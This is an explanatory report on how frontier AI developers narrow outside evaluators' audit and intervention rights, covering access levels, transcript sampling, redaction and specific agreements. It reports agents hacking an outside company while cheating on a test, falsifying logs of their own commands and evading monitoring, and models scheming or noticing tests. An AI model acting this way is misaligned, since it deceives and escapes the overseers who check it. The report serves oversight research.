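# How AI developers implement outside audit and intervention rights in weakened form

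## What outsiders have asked for, and what counts as a weaker version

In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The first phase limits METR to a single training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreement but said it does not meet Altman's pledge.

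A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Governments, researchers and campaigners have asked these companies for two kinds of right. An audit right entitles an outsider to inspect a developer's systems, records or practices and report on them. An intervention right entitles an outsider to delay, change, restrict or stop a system's training or use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for both in a June 2026 essay summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site. He wanted qualified third parties to carry out mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk, and he cited the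 US aviation regulator as a template.

The right to audit and the right to intervene can easily exist without each other. An auditor with full access may find a serious fault but have no power to do more than write it down, while an agency that can halt a release may have nobody inside the company to tell it when a halt is needed.

A weakened implementation is a procedure that a developer offers in response to a demand but that lets the outsider see, say or do less than the demand required. The term applies whatever the reason for the shortfall, so a restriction may be sensible and still count. Companies have to protect trade secrets and prevent theft of their models. OpenAI wrote that its November terms balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and the company told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces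 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Most evaluators today have only permission, so "entitlement" is also a strong word for their position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

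### What there is to inspect, and when

A frontier model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, an algorithm runs through a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment. Engineers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI (2025) described this sequence in its system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model) for GPT-4.5.

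Newer models also go through a lot of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI trained its o-series models this way on chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a model can get high scores by fooling the grader, training makes it more likely to do so, which is one reason evaluators want to examine this stage as well as the finished model. A run is one continuous stretch of this training. It produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from different moments, and transcripts, which record what the model was asked, reasoned, said and did in each session.

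Staff test the model during and after training. They pose questions or set up scenarios and study the responses, either to find out what the model can do or to catch bad behaviour. Meanwhile, the company may already be using the model in-house for programming and research, and some internal models are stronger than anything on sale. The public sees only the last step, when the company releases a version with safeguards and a system card.

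An outsider who first examines a model shortly before release has missed most of its development, when serious incidents can already happen. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes one from July 2026, in which OpenAI's internal agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A check at release would have come too late. To reconstruct such an event, an investigator needs the transcripts, a record of which alarms the developer's monitoring raised or failed to raise, and access to the people who were on duty.

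### From the 2023 promises to the White House Accord

The first widely publicised promises came in 2023, when the Biden administration negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. A second group, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined that September. The companies agreed to internal and external testing of their systems, but The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted that they faced no punishment for not following through. President Biden also issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Seventeen months later, he signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models before release (PPC Land, 2026).

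At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further on paper by agreeing to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The companies were to set these thresholds themselves, which makes the commitment weaker than the stopping rule it resembles. They had to explain how outsiders took part in the risk assessment, if any did, but they were not required to include any.

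Legislators tried to make companies' promises legally binding. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Anthropic later backed bills in California, New York and Illinois that The Decoder describes as transparency bills, and Amodei argued in his June essay that transparency was no longer enough. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down and on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Altman then echoed the demand for access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would verify "at the level of nuts and bolts" that a company follows its stated safety practices, and would report incidents.

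In this kind of work, called embedded assessment, outsiders evaluate a company from inside it, with access to internal systems and staff. OpenAI calls these outsiders "assessors". Employee-level access, the standard that Amodei and Altman named, means access to tools, records and colleagues comparable to what a staff member doing similar work would have.

On 29 September 2026 the White House published a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

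- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- assessments by an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they turn up

The accord provides for outside review in one clause, printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended." The company itself decides what is intended, so if it builds a minimal set of controls and they run as designed, an auditor can truthfully report that they meet the standard.

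The clause does not specify who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see, how often the assessment takes place or whether the public learns the result. The Accord leaves standards to regular meetings of the companies and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. What counts as "independent" is also open to argument. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture has a separate business with Anthropic promoting its AI tools to large firms.

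Outsiders get no right to intervene, because the company's own team and board are responsible for seeing that problems are fixed. The Accord is also not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the signatories allowed that it might make sense to write the steps into law later. The Axios reporter Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the day's terms as "police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was more positive, saying that commitments from every major American lab should give people more confidence. He has a point about breadth, because six competitors have now publicly accepted that outsiders should check their safeguards.

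### Five ways a right can shrink

The easiest part of an audit to narrow is its scope, meaning the models, records, period and questions that the evaluator may examine. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 examined whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR stated that its summary did not cover the model's alignment. The evaluator may choose such a limit itself, and a narrow study can be good. It becomes a weakened audit when someone asked for a broader study and the company presents the narrow one as a response to that request.

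Developers can also limit how much access evaluators get. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect or alter the weights and the activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it works. Access to staff and internal discussions can be limited too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's new evaluators can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that those who may talk to employees start from a pre-approved list. OpenAI replies that they can ask to speak to others. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that later signed one of the November agreements, warned in May that without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control.

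Outside evaluators often run out of time before anything else. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four. AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio was reporting against, puts the time often needed for an independent evaluation at 20 business days or more. The short schedule also led SecureBio to narrow the scope of its work. Having too few people can have a similar effect. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below a human researcher's.

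An evaluator with full access may still be unable to publish what it finds, because developers commonly keep the right to redact reports before publication. METR spent months studying how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research, then had to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most shaped METR's conclusions about risk. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears directly on how long the acceleration can last. A less visible form of control is attestation, which requires the developer to confirm information before an evaluator can report it. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can report what its team learns in conversation with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to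 confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly.

The last way to weaken a right is to leave the evaluator's access unchanged but adjust the threshold, the level of capability, risk, revenue or computing power above which a duty or power applies. If the threshold is high enough, the duty never takes effect. The company can also be allowed to judge for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. In an August update to its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI found that neither reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement, and it kept the existing safeguards. In November it decided that GPT-6.2 Astra did reach that level but a sibling model, Sol, did not. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for the admission, so companies do not always judge in their own favor. But OpenAI both set the threshold and decided which models reached it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar practice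 in which developers evaluate whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release, and outside assessments can "complement and support" the process. Amodei's June proposal would have given a government agency the power to overrule developers.

### Weaker than what?

Whether a right has been weakened depends on the baseline, which could be what outsiders demanded, what the developer pledged, or what it did before. Outside demands show what independent people think the job requires, but those people do not bear the burden of meeting them and may ask for more than they expect to get. A developer's own pledge is harder for it to dismiss as unreasonable, but pledges are often vague, and a company may have made more than one. Earlier practice is a matter of record, but it is a low standard for developers that began with very little.

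Whether the METR agreement counts as weaker depends on the standard used. In October, METR published a proposal for a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions. The agreement is weaker by that standard, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed.

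Whether OpenAI's new assessments meet its own commitments depends on which commitment is used as the standard. Assessing one training run falls far short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators until the company fired him, called that promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to walk back quietly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI ties the assessments to the White House Accord, which asks for so much less that Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they satisfy it.

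OpenAI's current arrangement looks best when compared with its earlier practice. The company told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of its o3 model in 2025 received early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). METR can now sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and it sets its own priorities within that run. This is deeper access than the 2025 testers had. The arrangement compares less well with the summer, when researchers spent six days on site over three visits after the Hugging Face break-in. Those researchers were investigating something that had gone wrong in the outside world. METR had asked to examine internal incidents of that sort, but the first phase of its alignment assessment excludes any that happened outside the chosen run.

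## What an auditor needs to see, and what each restriction costs

Evaluators use checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records for different purposes, and none can replace another. Transcripts show what a model did in past sessions. Evaluators have to run the model themselves to find out what it would do in a new situation, and they may need to look inside it to find out whether it has abilities it does not display. Monitoring records are evidence more about the company than the model, since they show whether staff would have noticed a problem.

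*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classifies the access that outsiders need to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. It distinguishes what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. A developer can be generous with one of these while restricting the others.

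### What evaluators can do with a model

Black-box access is more useful than it sounds. Developers can give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse dangerous requests, and can switch off the separate classifiers that block harmful questions and answers. Evaluators can then measure what the model can do on requests that the public version would refuse. If they can also read the chain of thought, they have a better chance of telling whether the model failed a task because it could not do it or because it held back. But they only learn how the model responds to the inputs they try, and a rare answer may take a huge number of attempts to appear.

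Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers. The most useful are log-probabilities, which record how likely the model is to produce each possible next fragment of text. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 50,000 attempts. An auditor with black-box access could ask 10,000 times and would most likely never see it. With log-probabilities, the auditor can run that answer through the model once and calculate its chance from the probabilities of its fragments.

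With white-box access, evaluators can read the activations and compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output. They can then search systematically for an attack on the model's safeguards, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. They can also fine-tune the model on a task it seems unable to do. If it performs well after very little training, it probably had most of the ability already.

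Charnock and colleagues define three levels, AL1 to AL3, by combining these kinds of access with different amounts of information. At each level, readers still have to take on trust whatever the evaluator cannot check.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What readers still take on trust | Where it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | The developer's account of its training, its own tests and its safeguards; that no dangerous ability lay beyond the evaluator's prompts | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
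| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | That nothing important lay in the internals or records the evaluator did not get | A model with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | That the records are genuine and complete, and that the developer uses or sells the same model it supplied for testing | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

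The names for these levels can mislead. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues believe these phrases correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If so, "best practice" is the lowest level, and a developer could truthfully claim to follow it while giving evaluators black-box access and very little information.

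Auditors need information about a developer's testing even when they have good access to the model. If a developer reports that its model failed a test of biological knowledge, an outsider cannot tell what the failure means without knowing whether the developer tested a fine-tuned version and how many runs it discarded. Evaluators who can see the developer's methods and results can look for gaps in them and check whether the developer set its danger thresholds sensibly.

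Developers give outside evaluators anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days with a model before release. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again. A rushed evaluation can miss an ability, or overstate one because nobody had time to repeat a surprising result. Evaluators also need the model to remain available after the developer has replaced it, or no one can repeat their work.

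### What an audit can establish about a company

An evaluator with complete access to a model might still not know whether the company running it leaves its agents unsupervised, stores the weights carelessly or ignores its own safety staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes audits of whole organisations, covering their computing hardware and management as well as their models. It warns against abstraction errors, its term for drawing conclusions about an entire system after examining one component.

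The four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor mostly examines the properties of one system and relies heavily on what the company provides, so readers have to trust that information and the company's account of nearly everything outside the system. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the organisation. Readers still have to assume that the company did not hide or doctor the evidence.

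An AAL-3 auditor would make fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes, but a determined company might still get away with a serious deception. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out material deception, and readers would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, for both technical and organisational reasons. So even if a company met all their near-term recommendations, the public would still have to trust that it had not deceived its auditor.

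Several of the 48 authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, which stand to gain from a bigger role for outside audits. But the levels also limit what auditors may claim, because an auditor who uses them must state how much of a conclusion rests on the company's word. Because a developer can change its models and software within days of an audit, the authors also want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

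### Yardsticks for evaluators inside the building

Access levels are a poor guide to embedded assessment, where much of what evaluators learn comes from colleagues and live systems. In September 2026, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published a more detailed scheme in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to settle, and focuses on the risks from AI that companies use in-house.

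| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with the access of staff who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
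| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | Ongoing presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
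| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body; later, a government body for grave unresolved cases |

Evaluators need all three sources of information because each can expose faults in the others. A policy document might require staff to review every alarm within an hour. Staff might say in interviews that nobody follows the rule at weekends, and a test on the live system might show that the alarm never goes off. METR found a fault like this at Anthropic, where changing one software setting was enough to route an agent's activity around the monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

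Charnock and colleagues also propose that developers grant requests for further relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should give to the evaluator. If evaluators had to justify each request instead, they would have to do so before knowing what the material contains, which is hard when they are looking for something unexpected.

Their timing recommendations address a similar problem. A company that chooses when it is assessed may invite evaluators when it expects a good result. A fixed visit gives the company time to clean up problems beforehand, and may end just as the evaluators find something interesting. Continuous presence avoids these problems, but evaluators who share an office with company staff for a year tend to befriend them, which can make the evaluators less impartial. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the embedded team's peers from outside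 the company periodically review its findings.

That same month, the AI Evaluator Forum, which is behind the AEF-1 standard, addressed independence in a public letter, *Minimum conditions for embedding evaluators*. As Charnock and colleagues summarise its conditions, evaluators should have the final word on what their reports say, declare and manage any conflicts of interest, have no major business dealings with the developer, and take no payment that depends on what they find. These conditions concern whether evaluators can honestly report what they saw, but do not guarantee that they saw enough. An evaluator with complete editorial freedom could still write a misleadingly reassuring report about a small, unrepresentative set of records.

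METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misalignment focused more on what evaluators would see. METR had already considered the practical needs in July, in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. Drawing partly on that post, Charnock and colleagues list agent transcripts, intermediate checkpoints, the agents' environments, and enough compute to run the models.

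Auditors need checkpoints because bad behaviour can come and go during training. A model may start to scheme, appearing to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, and then stop showing it in its written reasoning. An evaluator with only the final version would see no sign of this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) measured how often OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might be being tested. The rate rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of reinforcement learning, a change that nobody could have traced from the finished model alone.

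Evaluators need computing capacity, which is easy to overlook. Without it, they may have a legal right to a million transcripts but no means of reading them. In the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 at ordinary prices for model access. A developer that opens its archive but provides no computing budget limits the audit as much as one that supplies fewer records.

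### How many transcripts are enough?

Invented numbers make the effect of a restriction easier to see. A developer has 1,000,000 transcripts of its internal agents at work. In 20 of them, an agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging its task and hiding the evidence, and nobody knows which 20.

An evaluator draws 10,000 transcripts at random, or 1% of the total. Each bad transcript has a 1% chance of being in the sample and a 99% chance of staying out of it. The chance that all 20 stay out is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%, so the chance of catching at least one is:

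1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

With 150,000 transcripts, each of the 20 bad ones has an 85% chance of being missed, and the chance of catching at least one rises to 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%.

That assumes the evaluator recognises serious misbehaviour every time. If the evaluator recognises only half the cases it sees, each case has a 0.5% chance of being included in the sample of 10,000 and recognised, and the overall chance of catching any falls from 18% to about 10%. The evaluator may recognise fewer than half when agents try to conceal what they did. During the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to falsify the record of their own commands, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found such techniques in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

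Finding nothing in a random sample of 10,000 transcripts also doesn't show that the archive has no bad ones. If the archive contained almost 300 bad transcripts, a sample of that size would still miss all of them one time in twenty. If the evaluator spotted only half of the bad transcripts they read, the same would be true with almost 600 in the archive.

Now suppose that all 20 bad transcripts come from cybersecurity tests, which produced 50,000 of the million transcripts. An evaluator who suspects this and is free to choose the sample can draw all 10,000 transcripts from those tests. Each bad transcript then has a one-in-five chance of being selected, so the evaluator is almost certain to find at least one. If the developer excludes cybersecurity tests from the scope, the evaluator can read all the other 950,000 transcripts without finding a bad one.

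| Transcripts read | How the evaluator gets them | Share of bad cases recognised | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | At random from the full million | All | 18% |
| 10,000 | At random from the full million | Half | 10% |
| 150,000 | At random from the full million | All | 96% |
| 150,000 | At random from the full million | Half | 79% |
| 10,000 | At random from the cybersecurity tests, at the evaluator's choice | All | 99% |
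| 950,000 | Everything except the cybersecurity tests, at the developer's choice | All | 0% |

Who chooses the transcripts therefore matters at least as much as how many there are. Depending on the selection, reading 10,000 transcripts can give an auditor anything from no chance of finding a problem to near certainty. A developer that announces the sample size without explaining how the transcripts were chosen has left out the more important fact.

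This can happen even when the developer is honest. It might exclude cybersecurity tests because the transcripts describe working attacks, which is a good reason to be careful with them. But the most sensitive records often come from the work in which agents have the most freedom to do damage. High overall coverage can hide the same problem. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, yet its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

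A developer can also narrow the scope by withholding whole training runs. Suppose the million transcripts in the invented example came from 100 runs of equal size, and all 20 cases occurred in one of them. An evaluator given one run at random would again have 10,000 transcripts, but would have only a 1% chance of receiving the run that contains the cases. A random sample of the same size from the whole archive would have an 18% chance of including at least one case.

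The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, has accepted part of this argument. Its technical report on third-party assessments (2025) describes open-ended work in which outsiders choose their own methods and can offer "fresh perspectives" on a developer's safety conclusions. Those perspectives are much less fresh if the developer selects the material the outsiders examine.

Evaluators who can choose which sessions to read need a random sample as well as a targeted one, because a targeted sample is good for finding problems but poor for estimating how common they are. To check that the sample is random, they also need a list of every session the company has recorded. The records may still be incomplete. METR and Redwood estimated that around 10% of agent activity in the Hugging Face investigation was missing from the transcripts because the agents' computing environments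 had reset or shut down early.

### The case for keeping evaluators at a distance

A company that gave outside auditors all the access they asked for could create the kind of disaster the audit was supposed to prevent. A thief who copied the weights of a frontier model could run it without the developer's safeguards. Remote evaluation usually requires passwords or keys that work over the internet, and stolen credentials are among the most common ways attackers get into an organisation. With deep enough access, an intruder could also remove a model's safety controls or insert a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.

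Evaluators are attractive targets because they may hold access to several companies' models at once. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole one of its keys, which gave access only to models that were already public, and later probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer could reasonably worry about a similar theft of a key to an unreleased model with its refusals removed.

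Even modest access can leak some secrets. Charnock and colleagues note in their January paper that an evaluator can work out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities. Someone who spends a month with Anthropic's engineers and the next month with OpenAI's could also unintentionally reveal how one company solves a problem. Evaluators on site will overhear conversations unrelated to their work, and staff may tell them things over lunch that the staff have not told their managers.

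Legal exposure also makes companies cautious. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI developer might worry that a frank audit would end up in front of a jury. While audits are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take on this risk. In the September paper, Charnock and colleagues concede that this could discourage participation, but they argue that developers will largely have to accept the risk, since an audit that could never turn up anything embarrassing would provide no assurance.

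Supporting outside auditors can also take considerable staff time. Anthropic said that an early collaboration with METR required "significant science and engineering support". A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, who claimed first-hand knowledge of the work, said that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems while trying to keep a model running for METR, and that the contacts at both organisations kept changing. The commenter suggested that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too.

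### Which restrictions better security would make unnecessary

Many of these dangers come from how evaluators get access. Developers can give them deep access without handing over a copy of the model, an approach researchers call structured access. Evaluators request a particular activation or a round of fine-tuning, and the company runs the request on its own computers, where the weights stay. If this works, fear of weight theft no longer justifies refusing all white-box testing. The developer might still limit or log requests for log-probabilities, which can reveal details of the model's design. More ambitious tools that would let evaluators compute on data they cannot read are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

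If evaluators work on site, no one has to send keys over the internet. They can use company laptops in a locked room, leave their phones outside and submit their notes for a security check before they go. Other fields already have similar arrangements. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable office and read-only access to a bank's systems, and experts in American patent cases examine the other side's source code on a secured computer and may not take copies away. Such arrangements let a developer protect its transcripts, monitoring systems and internal documents without withholding them altogether.

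The usual safeguards against evaluators taking what they learn to a competitor are vetting and a cooling-off period during which they may not work for one. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators bound by such terms could pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. This tiered vetting would let a few people study a model's architecture while their colleagues worked from ordinary records, so the company would have little reason to bar the whole team. But the company should not have an unlimited right to reject individuals, because it could use vetting to exclude the evaluators it finds most difficult.

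Fear of exposing training methods does not justify a complete ban on inspecting them either. Apollo has argued that reinforcement learning tasks are mainly sensitive in bulk, so a company could safely show evaluators a sample, provided the evaluators choose it or it is drawn at random. Checkpoints are even easier to share, because a developer can offer them through the same kind of interface as a finished model. Evaluators can test them while training continues, so the testing need not delay a release. The extra work for staff is harder to eliminate, though standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce it.

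Publication requires a different remedy, since evaluators cannot publish a finding and also keep it in a locked room. Developers need some power to redact, for instance to hide a security flaw until they have fixed it. Charnock and colleagues would limit this power to sensitive information, forbid companies from removing a finding because it is unfavourable, and have evaluators state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block a report entirely. This might persuade nervous companies to take part, but if a developer used it, the public would learn only that a review had happened. Their final recommendations call for detailed public reports without such a veto.

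These security measures can weaken an audit. Escorts and activity logs protect the developer's secrets, but they also let the developer see which leads the evaluators are following. Requiring lawyers to check all notes can make the work very slow. The audit terms have to limit what the developer may do with such information and include a quick way to settle disputes over access.

Evaluators rarely need to take model weights off site, copy an entire training set or read employees' personal messages, so a company that refuses such requests has probably not damaged the audit. It is much harder to justify withholding all transcripts from a risky category of work when evaluators could read them on a company laptop in a locked room.

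This reasoning cannot establish whether a particular restriction hid anything. The 20 bad transcripts in the example are an assumption. With a real developer, no outsider knows whether the excluded records contain 20 serious cases or none, and the evaluators would write the same clean report either way. To find out, someone has to examine the missing material later, or test the same systems with both shallow and deep access and compare the results.

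## Pledges compared with signed terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei and Altman made their pledges on the same day, 12 September 2026. Amodei said that outside evaluators should have employee-like access and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's lead, and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

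Amodei had also asked that evaluators verify safety practices and report incidents, so the pledges set a fairly high standard. Evaluators would stay at the company, see roughly what staff see, check whether the company does what it claims, and publish without asking permission. But nobody had defined "employee-like". An accountant at OpenAI and a researcher who trains its models are both employees, and neither necessarily knows the design of the next model.

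OpenAI began to fill in the details that same month. It said that labs and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts and disclose their methods and conflicts, and that assessors should control their findings while labs protect sensitive information. This is a reasonable way to run a study, but OpenAI was already promising less than Altman had. An assessor who has agreed to a fixed scope may have to ignore something odd in a neighbouring project, while an employee could usually ask about it.

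### The October negotiations over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The effect of such a bar on this small field would depend heavily on whether it applied to individuals or whole organisations. METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would only need separate teams under a bar on individuals. A bar on organisations would force it to choose one company, leaving the other with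 a less experienced evaluator.

Another person, who knew of past dealings with the labs, said that the information a company considers its most valuable intellectual property is often what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, a problem that separate teams cannot solve. For instance, a finding about how much AI is speeding up a lab's research would interest both a regulator and a competitor.

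Anthropic told Reuters that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with the company. Anthropic thus confirmed on the record part of what unnamed people had said about the talks, and it was keeping a veto over some evaluators' reports within a month of Amodei's essay.

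OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But a company that defines "confidential" broadly enough can remove most of what makes a report informative without needing to approve the full text. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind the labs already use, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

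Such clauses are common in the technology industry, and companies have good reason to stop contractors from publishing their secrets. But evaluators have little leverage to negotiate them, because they cannot work without the companies' permission. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and edited their report.

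By then, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the evaluators' public letter on minimum conditions. In it, they also ask for protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic made the promise easier to check by naming a particular group of its employees for comparison. If a member of the risk team can open a database and a METR researcher cannot, METR can point to that specific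 difference when it complains.

Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can therefore learn about a problem from a conversation and then look for the records, without having to know beforehand what to ask for.

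METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only within narrow categories that the agreement sets in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers then know that METR disputes the redaction, but not what the missing material would show.

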